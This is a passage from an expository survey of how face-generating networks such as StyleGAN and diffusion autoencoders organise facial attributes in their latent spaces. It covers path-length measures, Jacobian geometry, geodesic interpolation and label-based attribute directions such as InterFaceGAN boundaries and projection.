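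They average this over 100,000 samples and crop each picture to the face so that the background doesn't affect the score. They divide by $\epsilon^2$ because $d$ grows with the square of a small change. So despite its name, the score is an average squared speed, and halving it means the picture changes about 30% more slowly. *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) replaces the random choice of $t$ with a sum over equal intervals, which makes the estimate less random.

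The scores on FFHQ were as follows (lower is better). The last column counts only steps taken at the two ends of each path.

| Generator | Space | Whole path | Ends only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 |
| Traditional with mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 902.0 |
| Traditional with mapping network | W | 324.5 | 212.2 |
| Style-based, without noise inputs | W | 446.2 | 376.6 |
| Style-based, with noise inputs | W | 200.5 | 160.6 |
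| Style-based, with noise inputs and 90% style mixing | W | 234.0 | 195.9 |

Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator more than doubled the path length in Z, but the path length in W was shorter than the original generator's in Z. This fits the argument that facial features can vary along straighter paths in W than Z allows.

Without noise inputs, the style-based generator scored 446.2, worse than the traditional generator. Adding noise inputs cut the score to 200.5. A likely reason is that without separate noise the code must also determine where individual hairs fall, so every small step rearranges them. Noise inputs hardly changed how well flat boundaries separated the attributes in W (3.61 without noise and 3.54 with it), so most of the drop in the path score probably has little to do with how the network represents age or smiling. The published model scores slightly higher,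 at 234.0, because of style mixing, which Karras and colleagues suspect makes it harder for W to encode attributes that involve both coarse and fine layers.

Path length also has to be interpreted alongside a measure of variety and quality, because a generator that always produced the same face would get zero, the best possible score.

### Features that appear midway

Karras and colleagues introduced the measure partly because Laine had described in 2018 how a feature absent from both ends of a path can appear in the middle. For example, a path between two faces without glasses might pass through a face with glasses.

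If a single flat boundary in W separated the codes of faces with glasses from those without, a face would have glasses whenever some weighted sum of the numbers in its code exceeded a threshold. On a straight line between two codes, the sum at any point is a weighted average of the sums at the two ends, so it cannot exceed both. If glasses appear midway between two faces without them, there is therefore no such boundary.

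In Z, the same observation is weaker evidence, because slerp alone can produce the effect. When two codes are at right angles, their slerp midpoint is 0.71 times their sum. If the threshold for glasses is 1.2 and each end scores 1.0, neither end has glasses, but the midpoint scores 1.41 and does, even though the boundary is flat.

Straight lines in W can also leave the region that the mapping network fills. Karras and colleagues expected the synthesis network to produce worse images there, and the last column of the table is consistent with this. In W, the image changes more slowly at the ends of a path, which are codes the mapping network produced, than on average along the path. In Z, where they argue that there are no unfilled regions, the two rates are almost the same.

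An average over many paths also doesn't show how jerky a single path can be. *Toward individual-level calibration in affect recognition with perceptual adjustment queries* (2026) describes an attempt to animate a change of expression with DiscoFaceGAN, a face generator with a separate code for expression. The code changed in equal steps, but the face looked almost still for most of the frames and then suddenly changed expression. The paper attributes this partly to the curved geometry of the generator and partly to the way people perceive facial movements.

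### From the Jacobian to the shortest path

Equal steps in the code can change the picture by very different amounts, and the *Jacobian* of the generator describes these differences. It is the matrix $J$ of derivatives that records how much each pixel (or each value in a perceptual network) changes when each number in the code changes. For a small step $\delta$,

$$G(z + \delta) \approx G(z) + J\delta$$

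so the squared size of the change in the picture is

$$\|J\delta\|^2 = \delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta = \delta^\top M(z)\,\delta$$

The matrix $M(z) = J^\top J$, called the *pulled-back metric*, measures steps in the latent space by how much they change the picture. *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) notes that it is strictly a metric only where $J$ has full column rank, meaning that every change to the code changes the picture.

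The *singular values* of $J$ are the rates of change along a set of perpendicular directions. If a code has two numbers and the singular values are 10 and 0.1, a step of 0.01 changes the picture by 0.1 in the fast direction and by 0.001 in the slow one. The eigenvalues of $M$ are the squares of the singular values, here 100 and 0.01, so they differ by a factor of 10,000. A step halfway between the two directions changes the picture at a rate of $\sqrt{(100 + 0.01)/2} = 7.07$. This is close to the fast rate, so measuring it alone would not reveal the slow direction.

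Adding up the changes along a path $\gamma$ gives its length, which Syrota and colleagues used to define distances between faces. Adding up half the squared rates gives its energy:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \dot\gamma^\top M(\gamma)\,\dot\gamma\;dt$$

Here $\dot\gamma$ is the velocity of the code. Perceptual path length is thus closer to an average energy than an average length. A *geodesic* is a path that is locally the shortest. Minimising the energy gives the same path and also makes the picture change at a steady rate.

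The shortest path, measured by how much the picture changes along it, is not always straight. Suppose moving the code by 1 normally changes the picture by 1, but a straight path of length 2 includes a stretch of length 1 where the picture changes ten times as fast, perhaps because glasses appear and vanish. The picture then changes by a total of $1 + 10 = 11$ along the straight path, but by only 4 along a detour of length 4 that avoids the stretch.

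One can start with a chain of codes along a straight line or arc, with the ends fixed. An optimiser then moves the codes in between until the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pictures stops falling. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) compared such a path, a geodesic, with straight-line (lerp) and arc (slerp) interpolation between the same endpoints. On a measure of how unevenly the picture changes, lerp scored 0.51, slerp 0.48 and the geodesic much lower. Since the optimiser had minimised a closely related quantity, this mainly confirms that the optimisation worked.

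### The geometry of trained generators

Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, computed this metric for a range of pretrained GANs, including the face generators Progressive GAN (StyleGAN's predecessor), StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. They measured the squared perceptual distance between the images generated from a code $z_0$ and from a nearby code. This distance is zero at $z_0$ and cannot be negative, so its first derivatives are zero there and its second derivatives give the metric. They repeated the calculation at 100 to 1,000 random codes per generator.

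In every generator, the image changed much faster along a few directions than along the rest. The eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so the rates of change, which are their square roots, differed by a factor of roughly 300 to 100,000. In the StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 face models, only 7 to 13 of the 512 directions in Z accounted for 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues, compared with 124 to 157 in W. The mapping network therefore does much of the stretching before the synthesis network begins. It turns the round cloud of codes in Z into an elongated one in W, and the metric in W does not account for this uneven spread.

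Wang and Ponce also explain why such large differences are easy to overlook. The squared rate along a random direction is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. In a space of $n$ dimensions, its variance across random directions is only $2/(n+2)$ times the variance of the eigenvalues. For $n = 512$ that is 257 times smaller, so random directions all seem about equally effective. StyleGAN2's training penalizes uneven rates of change, but it tests random directions, which Wang and Ponce suggest is why the eigenvalues remain uneven.

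The result hardly depended on how the researchers compared pictures. For BigGAN (a generator of many kinds of object), Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2, they recalculated the metric with plain pixel differences and with a standard index of structural similarity. The entries of the new matrices correlated with the original ones at 0.94 to 0.99. This makes it less likely that distances between faces merely reflect the chosen measure, at least when finding which directions matter most.

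Next they tested whether the fast directions at one face are also fast at another. They took the eigenvectors found at one code, measured the rates of change along them at a different code, and correlated the logarithms of these rates with the logarithms of the second code's own eigenvalues. The average correlation was 0.87 to 0.89 in W and 0.62 to 0.73 in Z, where a StyleGAN2 face model scored lowest. The correlation tends to be lower when the eigenvalues are more equal, as they are in W, so this bias cannot explain why W scored higher. Without logarithms, the fastest directions get most of the weight, and the comparison between W and Z is less clear. StyleGAN then scored 0.78 in W and 0.38 in Z, while one StyleGAN2 model scored 0.76 in W and 0.80 in Z.

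This similarity allowed Wang and Ponce to average the metric over many codes and use one set of directions for the whole space. In the face generators, the top directions turned the head and changed the apparent sex and age. In StyleGAN, these were eigenvectors 1, 3 and 5, and their effects looked similar on six randomly chosen faces. Generators with different designs also had similar top directions, which suggests that the directions depend more on the photographs than on the architecture. Wang and Ponce compare the method to a nonlinear form of principal component analysis, and it shares that technique's weakness. Turning the head ranks high because it changes many pixels, whether or not the network represents pose separately.

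To find out whether other people saw the same thing, they showed pictures from four generators to 185 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two produced human faces, one produced cats, and the fourth was BigGAN. Each trial moved five pictures along the same direction, which was one of the ten fastest, one of the ten slowest, or a random one at right angles to the 15 fastest.

| | Ten fastest | Random | Ten slowest |
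|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who noticed a change | 93.5% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
| Consistency across the five pictures (1–9) | 6.72 | 6.42 | 6.12 |
| Difficulty of describing the change (1–9) | 4.91 | 4.82 | 5.69 |

The steps along the fastest directions were 5 to 10 times smaller than the others, so moving the same distance along them changed the picture much more. But participants rated the random directions almost as consistent, and the difference in difficulty between random and fast directions was not statistically significant. The metric is therefore good at finding directions that visibly change the picture, but the study gives little reason to think that these directions match human concepts better than other visible directions do.

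The slowest directions form what Wang and Ponce call a "null" space, in which the code can move a long way with little or no visible effect. If $u$ is a direction that ages a face and $v$ lies in the null space, then $u + v$ ages the face in nearly the same way. Two researchers could therefore find ageing vectors that have the same effect but point in quite different directions, so the angle between two vectors is a poor guide to how similar their effects are. Wang and Ponce propose treating the vector that achieves the effect with the smallest step as the purest.

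The differences between fast and slow directions come at least partly from training. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights within each layer, the eigenvalues of most networks became more equal and the largest one shrank. In BigGAN, early and later layers amplified the same directions, but shuffling the weights ended this. They don't settle why training has this effect. The cause could be the limited number of ways in which real photographs vary, or a side effect of gradient-based training, which is known to align the layers of some much simpler networks.

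### Holding identity fixed

The same mathematics can find a path that changes one thing and keeps another constant. Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues (2022), in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, used it to change a person's hair or face shape without changing who the person appears to be. They represented identity by the 512 numbers that ArcFace, a face-recognition network, computes from a picture, since identity does not vary along a single scale as a smile does. They represented hair by the pixels in the hair region, and shape by the 3D positions of 468 points on the face.

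Let $f$ be the function from the code to whatever should stay fixed and $c$ the function to whatever should change, with Jacobians $J_f$ and $J_c$. The best small step solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \|J_c\,\delta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J_f\,\delta\|^2 \approx 0$$

The method first finds the directions along which $f$ hardly changes, then picks the ones among them that change $c$ most. A setting controls how much $f$ may change. Some change must be allowed because the code and the description of identity both have 512 numbers, so there may be no direction that leaves identity exactly the same.

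The best direction changes slightly after one step. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared straight paths, which keep the original direction, with curved paths, for which they recalculated the permitted directions at every step. Using StyleGAN2, they traced six four-step paths from each of 50 starting faces. Both kinds of path changed hair and face shape by similar amounts, but the curved paths changed identity less. The codes that depict one person therefore seem to lie on a curved surface in W, which a straight path gradually leaves. However, they used ArcFace both to steer the paths and to measure identity, so some of the preserved identity may be specific to ArcFace.

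For simple attributes, curved paths had no clear benefit over straight directions that applied to all faces. The two methods did about equally well for age, pose and smile, and the curved method failed more often for gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that attributes such as wearing glasses are close to all-or-nothing. A tiny step usually has no effect on them, so the local derivatives contain almost no information about which direction leads to a face with glasses. They also found that paths starting from light-skinned faces varied more than paths starting from dark-skinned ones, which they attribute to a bias in the faces StyleGAN2 produces.

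### Paths through likely images

A geodesic keeps the total change in the picture small, but the pictures along it may not look real. If the generator draws much the same smear throughout some region, a path can cross that region with little change in the picture. For this reason, Rygaard, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models* that geodesics do not always stay where images are likely under the model.

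Bethune, Vigouroux and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Energy, Find the Path*, make unlikely regions expensive to cross. They use an energy-based model, a network that assigns each image a number $E(x)$, which is low for likely images and high for unlikely ones. In the more successful of their two versions, the squared cost of a step is its ordinary squared length multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\,e^{-E(x)} + \beta}$$

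They chose the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that this factor is about 1 among real images and about 1,000 far from them. They tested the method on photographs of animal faces, using 50,000 paths from a cat to a dog. The Fréchet inception distance between images along the paths and real images was 42.47 for lerp, 32.67 for slerp and 16.47 for the new paths.

Rygaard and colleagues instead add a penalty to the energy of the path:

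$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \dot\gamma^\top M(\gamma)\,\dot\gamma\;dt + \lambda \int_0^1 -\log p(\gamma)\;dt$$

The penalty pushes the path towards likely images, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In Rygaard and colleagues' test on animal faces, this gave a distance of 150.50, compared with 187.25 for the cost factor of Bethune and colleagues. (Scores in the two studies are on such different levels that they can be compared only within each study.) The advantage was smaller in a high-resolution diffusion model, where their best version scored 172.70, compared with 184.21 for slerp and 200.62 for lerp. Lerp scored best on a second measure of realism, and Rygaard and colleagues saw no major difference in realism between the methods.

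Setting $\lambda$ too high makes the path jump. When no continuous series of likely images connects the two ends, the path passes quickly through the unlikely images between them. This may be right for some facial attributes. Few photographs show half a pair of glasses, so a path that stays realistic should make the glasses appear quite suddenly. *Beyond Unimodal Bases* (2026) found a similar conflict with handwritten digits, where the method with the most realistic intermediate images had longer and less even paths.

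Saito and Matsubara (2025) point out in *Be Tangential to Manifold* that the images with the highest likelihood under a model are often over-smoothed, so a path that seeks them out can lose texture and look like a cartoon. They prefer a path that runs alongside the real images at a constant level of likelihood. Their method uses the *score* of a diffusion model, the direction that most rapidly increases a noisy image's likelihood, which the denoising network already estimates. The score changes quickly when one moves away from realistic images and slowly when one moves among them. The metric $J_s^\top J_s$, where $J_s$ is the Jacobian of the score, therefore makes steps among realistic images shorter than steps of the same size away from them.

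In Saito and Matsubara's earlier tests on four pairs of images in Stable Diffusion, an automatic rating of how real the pictures looked was 0.716 for these paths, 0.704 for slerp and 0.389 for lerp, so slerp alone achieved nearly all of the improvement over lerp. They had to compute the paths between partly noised images because the score varied too erratically between clean ones. They thought this was probably because the model had memorised individual training images. None of these likelihood and score methods has a reported test on a generator trained only on human faces, so their results are more relevant to how to draw a good path than to what a face generator has learned.

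### Smooth paths and stored faces

Paths between faces can help show whether a model has memorised its training images. In *Latent Iterative Refinement Flow*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied flow matching, a method related to diffusion in which a network learns a velocity that carries each starting noise to an image. When they trained on only 20 or 50 points arranged in a spiral, the velocities pulled nearly every starting point towards one of the training points. They report the same kind of collapse for small subsets of FFHQ. In such a model, a path between two starting noises should stay on one stored face for a while and then jump to another. A gradual transition through convincing new faces is therefore good evidence against this simple kind of storage.

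Smoothness is weaker evidence for abstraction. A generator made of continuous functions turns any continuous path into a continuous series of pictures, even before training. An even rate of change doesn't require learning either, since the networks that Wang and Ponce scrambled mostly had more equal rates than the trained ones. A cross-fade between two photographs is smoother still. It is the shortest path between them in terms of pixels, and it needs only the two stored photographs.

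The intermediate faces on a path are more informative than the smoothness of the change, because a cross-fade shows both original faces at once in the middle. Li and colleagues found such ghostly images on straight lines through the latent space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which was built to compress pictures. When they interpolated through DiNO-VAE, an autoencoder whose codes line up with the features of a vision network, the intermediate faces were sharp and coherent.

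Even if every face along a path looks convincing, the path might work only for the two people at its ends, because the vector between them includes their differences in age, hair, lighting and background as well as in smiling. Testing whether the generator represents smiling in a general way requires a vector for the smile alone, and finding one takes more than two faces.

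## Finding facial attributes with labels

Differences unrelated to smiling can average out over many faces, but a person or a classifier must first label each face as smiling or not. The generator never receives these labels, because its training is already over. They are used only to find where the smiling faces lie in its latent space.

### Vector arithmetic

The idea came from research on language. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues showed that when words are represented as vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector whose nearest neighbour is "queen". Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried similar arithmetic on the codes of DCGAN, an early GAN. In one example, described in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), they took a man with glasses, subtracted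 a man without glasses, added a woman without glasses, and got a woman with glasses.

Arithmetic on the codes was unstable with one face of each kind but worked consistently with the average code of three faces. The same arithmetic on pixels gave only a noisy overlap of faces. A "turn" vector, made from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right, changed the pose of random faces.

Averaging matters because any two faces differ in many ways besides glasses. Suppose a face's code consists of 512 independent standard Gaussian numbers, an attribute depends on one direction, and half of all faces have it. The average codes of the two groups differ by about 1.6 along that direction. Chance differences in the other directions add up to a length of about $\sqrt{1024/n}$, where $n$ is the number of faces in each group, which is 18.5 for three faces and 1.0 for 1,000. A vector made from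 three faces of each kind would therefore consist mostly of chance differences unrelated to glasses. The sum could still produce a woman with glasses, but in the experiment she did not have to be the same woman as before.

Later studies averaged far more faces. *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks* (2018) made a smile vector from 1,000 smiling and 1,000 unsmiling faces, and *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019) used 2,000 of each. Both used models with an encoder, so they could work directly from labelled photographs. *GANspection* (2019) returned to the original kind of sum, using Progressive GAN. It added the difference between a smiling woman and a neutral woman to a neutral man, which produced a smiling man. It concluded that GANs learn meaningful representations. A few successful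 pictures are encouraging but don't show how often the sums work.

If people with glasses are older on average than people without, the difference between the two groups will include age no matter how many faces are used, because a large sample removes only chance differences.

### Fitting a boundary

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, looked for a flat boundary in the latent space, with the faces that have an attribute on one side and those that lack it on the other. They called the method InterFaceGAN. They first applied it to a Progressive GAN trained on a high-quality version of CelebA:

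1. They generated 500,000 faces from random codes. They needed so many partly because this generator rarely produces glasses.
2. A classifier trained on the CelebA labels scored every face for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. It also located five landmarks, which showed whether the head was turned to the left or the right.
3. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They left out the faces in between, such as middle-aged ones in the case of age, because the classifier is more likely to be wrong about them.
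4. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 70% of the remaining codes. An SVM looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups.
5. They took the boundary's *normal*, the vector $n$ of length 1 at right angles to it, as the direction for the attribute.

They tested each boundary on the 6,000 codes they had held back, and then on the 480,000 faces outside the two extreme groups. The table gives the percentage of faces on the correct side.

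| | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back extreme faces | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| All other faces | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

An SVM can separate a few hundred codes of 512 numbers each even if their labels are random, but this can't explain an accuracy above 95% on codes that weren't used to fit it.

The lower accuracy on ordinary faces may look like a failure, but both rows fit a moderately strong linear relationship. Suppose that a code's distance from the age boundary and the classifier's age score are both bell-shaped, with a correlation of 0.7. The two measures then agree on whether a face is older or younger than average for

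$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin 0.7}{\pi} \approx 75\%$$

of all faces, and for about 99% of those in the top and bottom 2%. A correlation of 0.7 would mean that a single direction accounts for about half of the variation in the age score. The rest could come from a curved relationship or from the classifier's mistakes.

The 80.1% accuracy for glasses is a weaker result than it looks. This generator rarely produces glasses, so always answering "no glasses" would probably be right more often.

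StyleGAN's designers used a similar procedure for their comparison of Z and W, and called the score *linear separability*. They generated 200,000 faces, discarded the half about which their classifiers were least confident, and fitted an SVM for each CelebA attribute. If $X_i$ is the side of the boundary on which a code lies and $Y_i$ is the classifier's label, the score is

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i \mid X_i)\Big)$$

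where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label.

The traditional generator's score of 10.78 in Z corresponds to an average uncertainty of 0.059 nats per attribute. The style-based generator's scores in W, 3.54 and 3.79, correspond to 0.032 and 0.033. For an attribute that half of all faces have, this uncertainty would put about 1.1% of faces on the wrong side of the boundary in the traditional generator and 0.5% in the style-based one. But an attribute that only 1% of faces have adds 0.056 nats even if its boundary is useless, so a good overall score doesn't mean all 40 boundaries work.

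### Moving along the normal

Sorting codes by an attribute does not show that the attribute can be controlled. Shen and colleagues tested control by moving codes along the normals to the sorting boundaries, and all five attributes changed as expected in both directions. The head turned continuously, although the labels distinguished only left from right.

Shen and colleagues could also produce faces in profile and many faces with glasses, although the training photographs include few of either. They regard this as strong evidence that the generator has learned interpretable qualities. The result makes it unlikely that the generator merely reproduces a few stored people with glasses. But it is a fairly weak test of recombination, because the training set contained some examples of both, and because Shen and colleagues showed selected pictures without measuring how often the edits succeed.

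They also labelled 4,000 badly generated pictures by hand and fitted a boundary for picture quality. Moving a picture's latent code along the boundary's normal gradually repaired its faults. A flat boundary can therefore exist for a property that isn't a facial attribute.

If a code moves too far, the face no longer looks like the same person. Shen and colleagues treated edits as unreliable beyond a distance of 5 from the boundary. The distance of a random Gaussian code from a boundary through the centre follows a standard Gaussian distribution, so it exceeds 5 less than once in a million codes. A code that far away is unusual in how much of its length lies in one direction, but its total length is ordinary. Moving a typical code from the boundary to a distance of 5 increases its length only from 22.6 to $\sqrt{512 + 25} \approx 23.2$.

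In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a StyleGAN2 trained on flattened facial skin, and wrapped the generated textures around the heads of simulated pedestrians. They labelled 5,000 generated textures and fitted an SVM in W for each attribute. Large steps along the beard direction distorted the skin, so they took larger steps from codes far on the beardless side and smaller ones from codes near or past the boundary, then pulled the result towards the average by truncation.

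Shen and colleagues also edited real photographs, which tests whether directions found on generated faces apply more widely. Progressive GAN reproduced the photographs poorly and tended to turn East Asian people into Western-looking ones, but the directions still edited the faces it produced. StyleGAN did much better when the researchers let $w$ differ from layer to layer and moved all the layers' codes in the same direction. These edits are evidence that the directions apply more widely, but where a model failed to reproduce the photograph, they show only that a direction works on another generated face.

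### Attributes that change together

Suppose that the score for an attribute is proportional to $n \cdot z$, and that the codes form a round Gaussian cloud, as they do in Z. The correlation between two scores is then the cosine of the angle between their normals:

$$\operatorname{corr}(n_1 \cdot z,\; n_2 \cdot z) = n_1 \cdot n_2 = \cos\theta$$

Shen and colleagues compared the two sides of this equation in Progressive GAN. Positive values mean that looking older, being male and wearing glasses tend to occur together.

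| Pair of attributes | Cosine between normals | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The columns agree well, which is good evidence that directions in Z describe these attributes at least approximately. *InterFaceGAN* (2020), the extended version of the study, also finds that the correlations in generated faces are very close to those in real photographs. This similarity is weaker evidence of abstraction, because a generator that had stored the photographs would match their correlations too.

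Because of these correlations, adding glasses to a face also tends to make it older and more masculine. Shen and colleagues' remedy is *projection*, which subtracts from one direction the part that points along another:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\,n_2$$

In a two-dimensional example, the age direction is $(1, 0)$ and the glasses direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Moving the code three units along the glasses direction changes it by $(1.8, 2.4)$, so the age score rises by 1.8 and the glasses score by 3. The overlap between the directions is 0.6. Subtracting $0.6 \times (1, 0)$ from the glasses direction leaves $(0, 0.8)$, or $(0, 1)$ after rescaling to length 1. Moving three units along this new direction changes the code by $(0, 3)$, so the age score stays the same and the glasses score rises by $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$.

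To keep several attributes constant, one subtracts the part of the direction that lies in the plane (or higher-dimensional space) spanned by their normals. Projection weakens the edit. With the cosines in the table, removing both age and gender from the glasses direction leaves 84% of its length, so the same change in glasses needs a step about 19% longer.

In Shen and colleagues' examples, moving along the projected direction added glasses with hardly any change in age or gender. If the generator could produce glasses only on older-looking faces, no direction would do this. The result is therefore some evidence that the generator can vary these attributes independently, even though they are correlated in the photographs.

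### Right angles in W

Shen and colleagues then compared StyleGAN's Z and W. When they aged a face, edits in W worked better than edits in Z, especially over long distances, but in both spaces ageing also tended to add glasses. Projection solved this in Z but had almost no effect in W, because the directions for age and glasses were already nearly at right angles, which left almost nothing to subtract. According to Shen and colleagues, W had encoded the two attributes together as one "style", so the direction for age included glasses even though it was nearly at right angles to the direction for glasses.

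This sounds contradictory, but right angles between two lists of numbers do not guarantee separate effects in the picture. Suppose that $w$ has only three numbers, which control age, glasses and something nearly invisible. (W has many directions that hardly change the picture.) An SVM may still give weight to the invisible number if it helps to sort the codes. Let the fitted directions be

$$n_{\text{age}} \propto (1,\; 0.5,\; 1), \qquad n_{\text{glasses}} \propto (0,\; 1,\; -0.5)$$

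The dot product of the two directions is $0 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so they are at right angles. But a step along the age direction still raises the glasses number by half as much as the age number. The invisible number cancels this overlap in the dot product but does not change the face. Shen and colleagues did not test whether this happens in StyleGAN, so it is only one possible explanation.

The equation linking angles to correlations also fails in W, because it assumes that codes spread equally in all directions, and the mapping network spreads them unevenly. Scoring the edited faces with the classifier again, as *InterFaceGAN* also does, is a safer way to judge a direction. If moving along the age direction raises the score for glasses, age and glasses are entangled, whatever the angle between their directions.

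### What the labels measure

Scoring the faces again makes the result depend even more on the classifier, which may have learned the same correlations as the generator. If the older people in CelebA often wear glasses, the classifier may give a face a higher age score just because it has glasses. An SVM trained on such scores would then include glasses in the age direction, even if the generator represented the two separately. The close match between angles and correlations doesn't show whether the generator itself links the attributes, because both measures come from the same classifier's scores.

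The labels are partly opinions. Moving along a direction for "Attractive" produces faces that the annotators would probably have called attractive, which may involve youth, make-up or flattering light. This does not show that the generator represents attractiveness. "Young" is also a judgement of appearance, since the annotators could not know anyone's actual age from the picture. Fitting directions to people's ratings of personality traits has the same problem.

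Other labels fit poorly with a flat boundary. Taken literally, "Mouth Slightly Open" lies between a closed mouth and a wide-open one, so no single flat boundary can separate it from both. "Blurry" describes the photograph rather than the face. The separability score gives these labels the same weight as "Eyeglasses".

A boundary that separates faces may not correspond to anything the generator uses. An SVM can sort codes by any number that varies with the label, including numbers that barely affect the picture. If moving a code along the boundary's normal makes the person look older, at least part of that direction affects the image. But the generator may still not have a single representation of age. Grey hair, wrinkles and a receding hairline could have separate causes inside the network, and the normal could be their sum. Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing individual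 style channels.

### Conditioning on other facial movements

*Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that deals with correlated labels while fitting the direction, which leaves less entanglement to remove afterwards. The paper studies *action units*, the individual movements into which the Facial Action Coding System divides expressions. For instance, action unit 1 raises the inner part of the eyebrows, and action unit 2 raises the outer part. People often make both movements together, so a direction fitted to one usually includes some of the other.

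They used the diffusion autoencoder that Preechakul and colleagues had introduced, and looked for directions in its summary code. Their data were about 45,000 images of 32 people, with the intensity of 12 action units marked in each. To find a direction for the inner brow, they included the label for the outer brow as an additional input. In its simplest form, this amounts to fitting

$$\hat{y}_{\text{inner}} = w \cdot z + c\,y_{\text{outer}} + b$$

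where $z$ is the code, $w$ the direction and $y_{\text{outer}}$ the labelled intensity of the outer-brow movement. Without the middle term, $w$ would also have to account for whatever the inner brow shares with the outer brow. With it, the label can account for the shared part, and $w$ is left mainly with what is specific to the inner brow.

Adding every available label would be a mistake. Suppose that raising the inner brow makes a face look surprised, and that opening the mouth does too. Among faces labeled "surprised", those with lowered brows will then mostly have open mouths, because something other than the brows must have made them look surprised. Conditioning on surprise therefore creates a link between brow and mouth that may not exist in faces generally, and this link can carry over into the direction. Statisticians call a shared effect like surprise a *collider*. Kirchner and colleagues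 leave out variables that the target movement itself causes. They identify these variables with a diagram of assumed causes, so the method depends on the diagram being correct.

Conditioning also requires labels for the attribute one wants to exclude. Glasses were not among the labels for the movements, so Kirchner and colleagues took a direction for glasses from CelebA and removed it by projection. This suppressed glasses that had appeared when they edited the upper eyelids or wrinkled the nose. They also compared projection and conditioning on two movements that occur together in a smile, raising the cheeks and pulling up the corners of the mouth. Projection removed the overlap completely, while conditioning could leave a slight overlap that they considered physiologically plausible.

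To measure the benefit, they compared edited faces with real photographs of the same people making the intended movement. On a structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, ordinary directions scored 0.8125, conditioning 0.8233, and conditioning with projection 0.8300. Given standard errors of about 0.003, these improvements are small, especially the one from adding projection.

A separate comparison used commercial software to detect the movements. The average absolute correlation between them was 0.16 in the real images and 0.09 in the generated ones. The lower figure may be about the minimum possible for this set of images, because each generated face had exactly one of 12 movements. One movement therefore ruled out the other 11, and even perfect edits would give correlations of $-1/11$, or about 0.09 in absolute value. A mixture of successful and faulty edits could also produce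 the same average.

A test on real faces is more convincing because it avoids some of the circularity of judging edits with the classifier that helped to find them. Kirchner and colleagues trained a new detector with and without the generated images. Adding them raised its average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from about 39% to 49% on people not in its training set. When one movement was present, the detector wrongly reported a second one in about 6.5% of cases, down from 14%. If the edits had routinely changed the wrong movements, training on them would probably have made these errors more common.

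### Boundaries compared with averages

The older method of subtracting one average from another is also still used. In a round cloud of codes, the difference of averages and the normal of the best flat boundary point the same way. They diverge when the numbers within a code are correlated. Suppose one number controls age and another controls glasses, with a correlation of 0.6, and a face has glasses whenever the second number is positive. The boundary's normal is $(0, 1)$, so moving along it adds only glasses, while moving along the difference of averages, $(0.6, 1)$, also ages the face.

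Boundaries don't always give better edits, even though this reasoning suggests they should give cleaner ones. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (Garibi, Kamenetsky et al., 2026) compared the two methods in an encoder that turns a photograph of a person into *identity tokens*, which a text-to-image model uses to depict the same person in new scenes. Each token is a list of numbers, and many tokens relate mainly to one part of the face, such as the eyes or lips. When directions were fitted to the CelebA labels, boundary normals worked better for subtle changes such as rosy cheeks, while differences of averages worked better for large ones such as baldness or a beard.

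They suggest that the SVM may recognise a beard from a few numbers that reliably indicate one, and ignore others that the model needs to generate one. The difference of averages includes everything that distinguishes the two groups, so it is more complete but less precise. Their evidence for the comparison is only example pictures, and the text-to-image model was trained on much more than portraits, so the finding may not carry over to StyleGAN. It does illustrate how the best direction for sorting faces can differ from the best direction for changing them.

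The tokens also allow more local edits. For attributes that affect much of the face, such as freckles or skin tone, Garibi and colleagues trained a separate SVM on each token and kept the tokens that predicted the label with at least 70% accuracy. Changing a single token usually had little effect, which suggests that information about an attribute is spread over several tokens. Changing all of them altered too much of the face, so most edits worked best on a selected group. For local features, they could choose the group without attribute labels. They crudely pasted another person's lips onto a portrait, encoded the picture before and after, and noted which 20 tokens had changed most. They repeated this with five to ten pairs of pictures and kept the tokens that came up most often. They could then use the same group to edit anyone else's lips.

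## Finding facial attributes without labels

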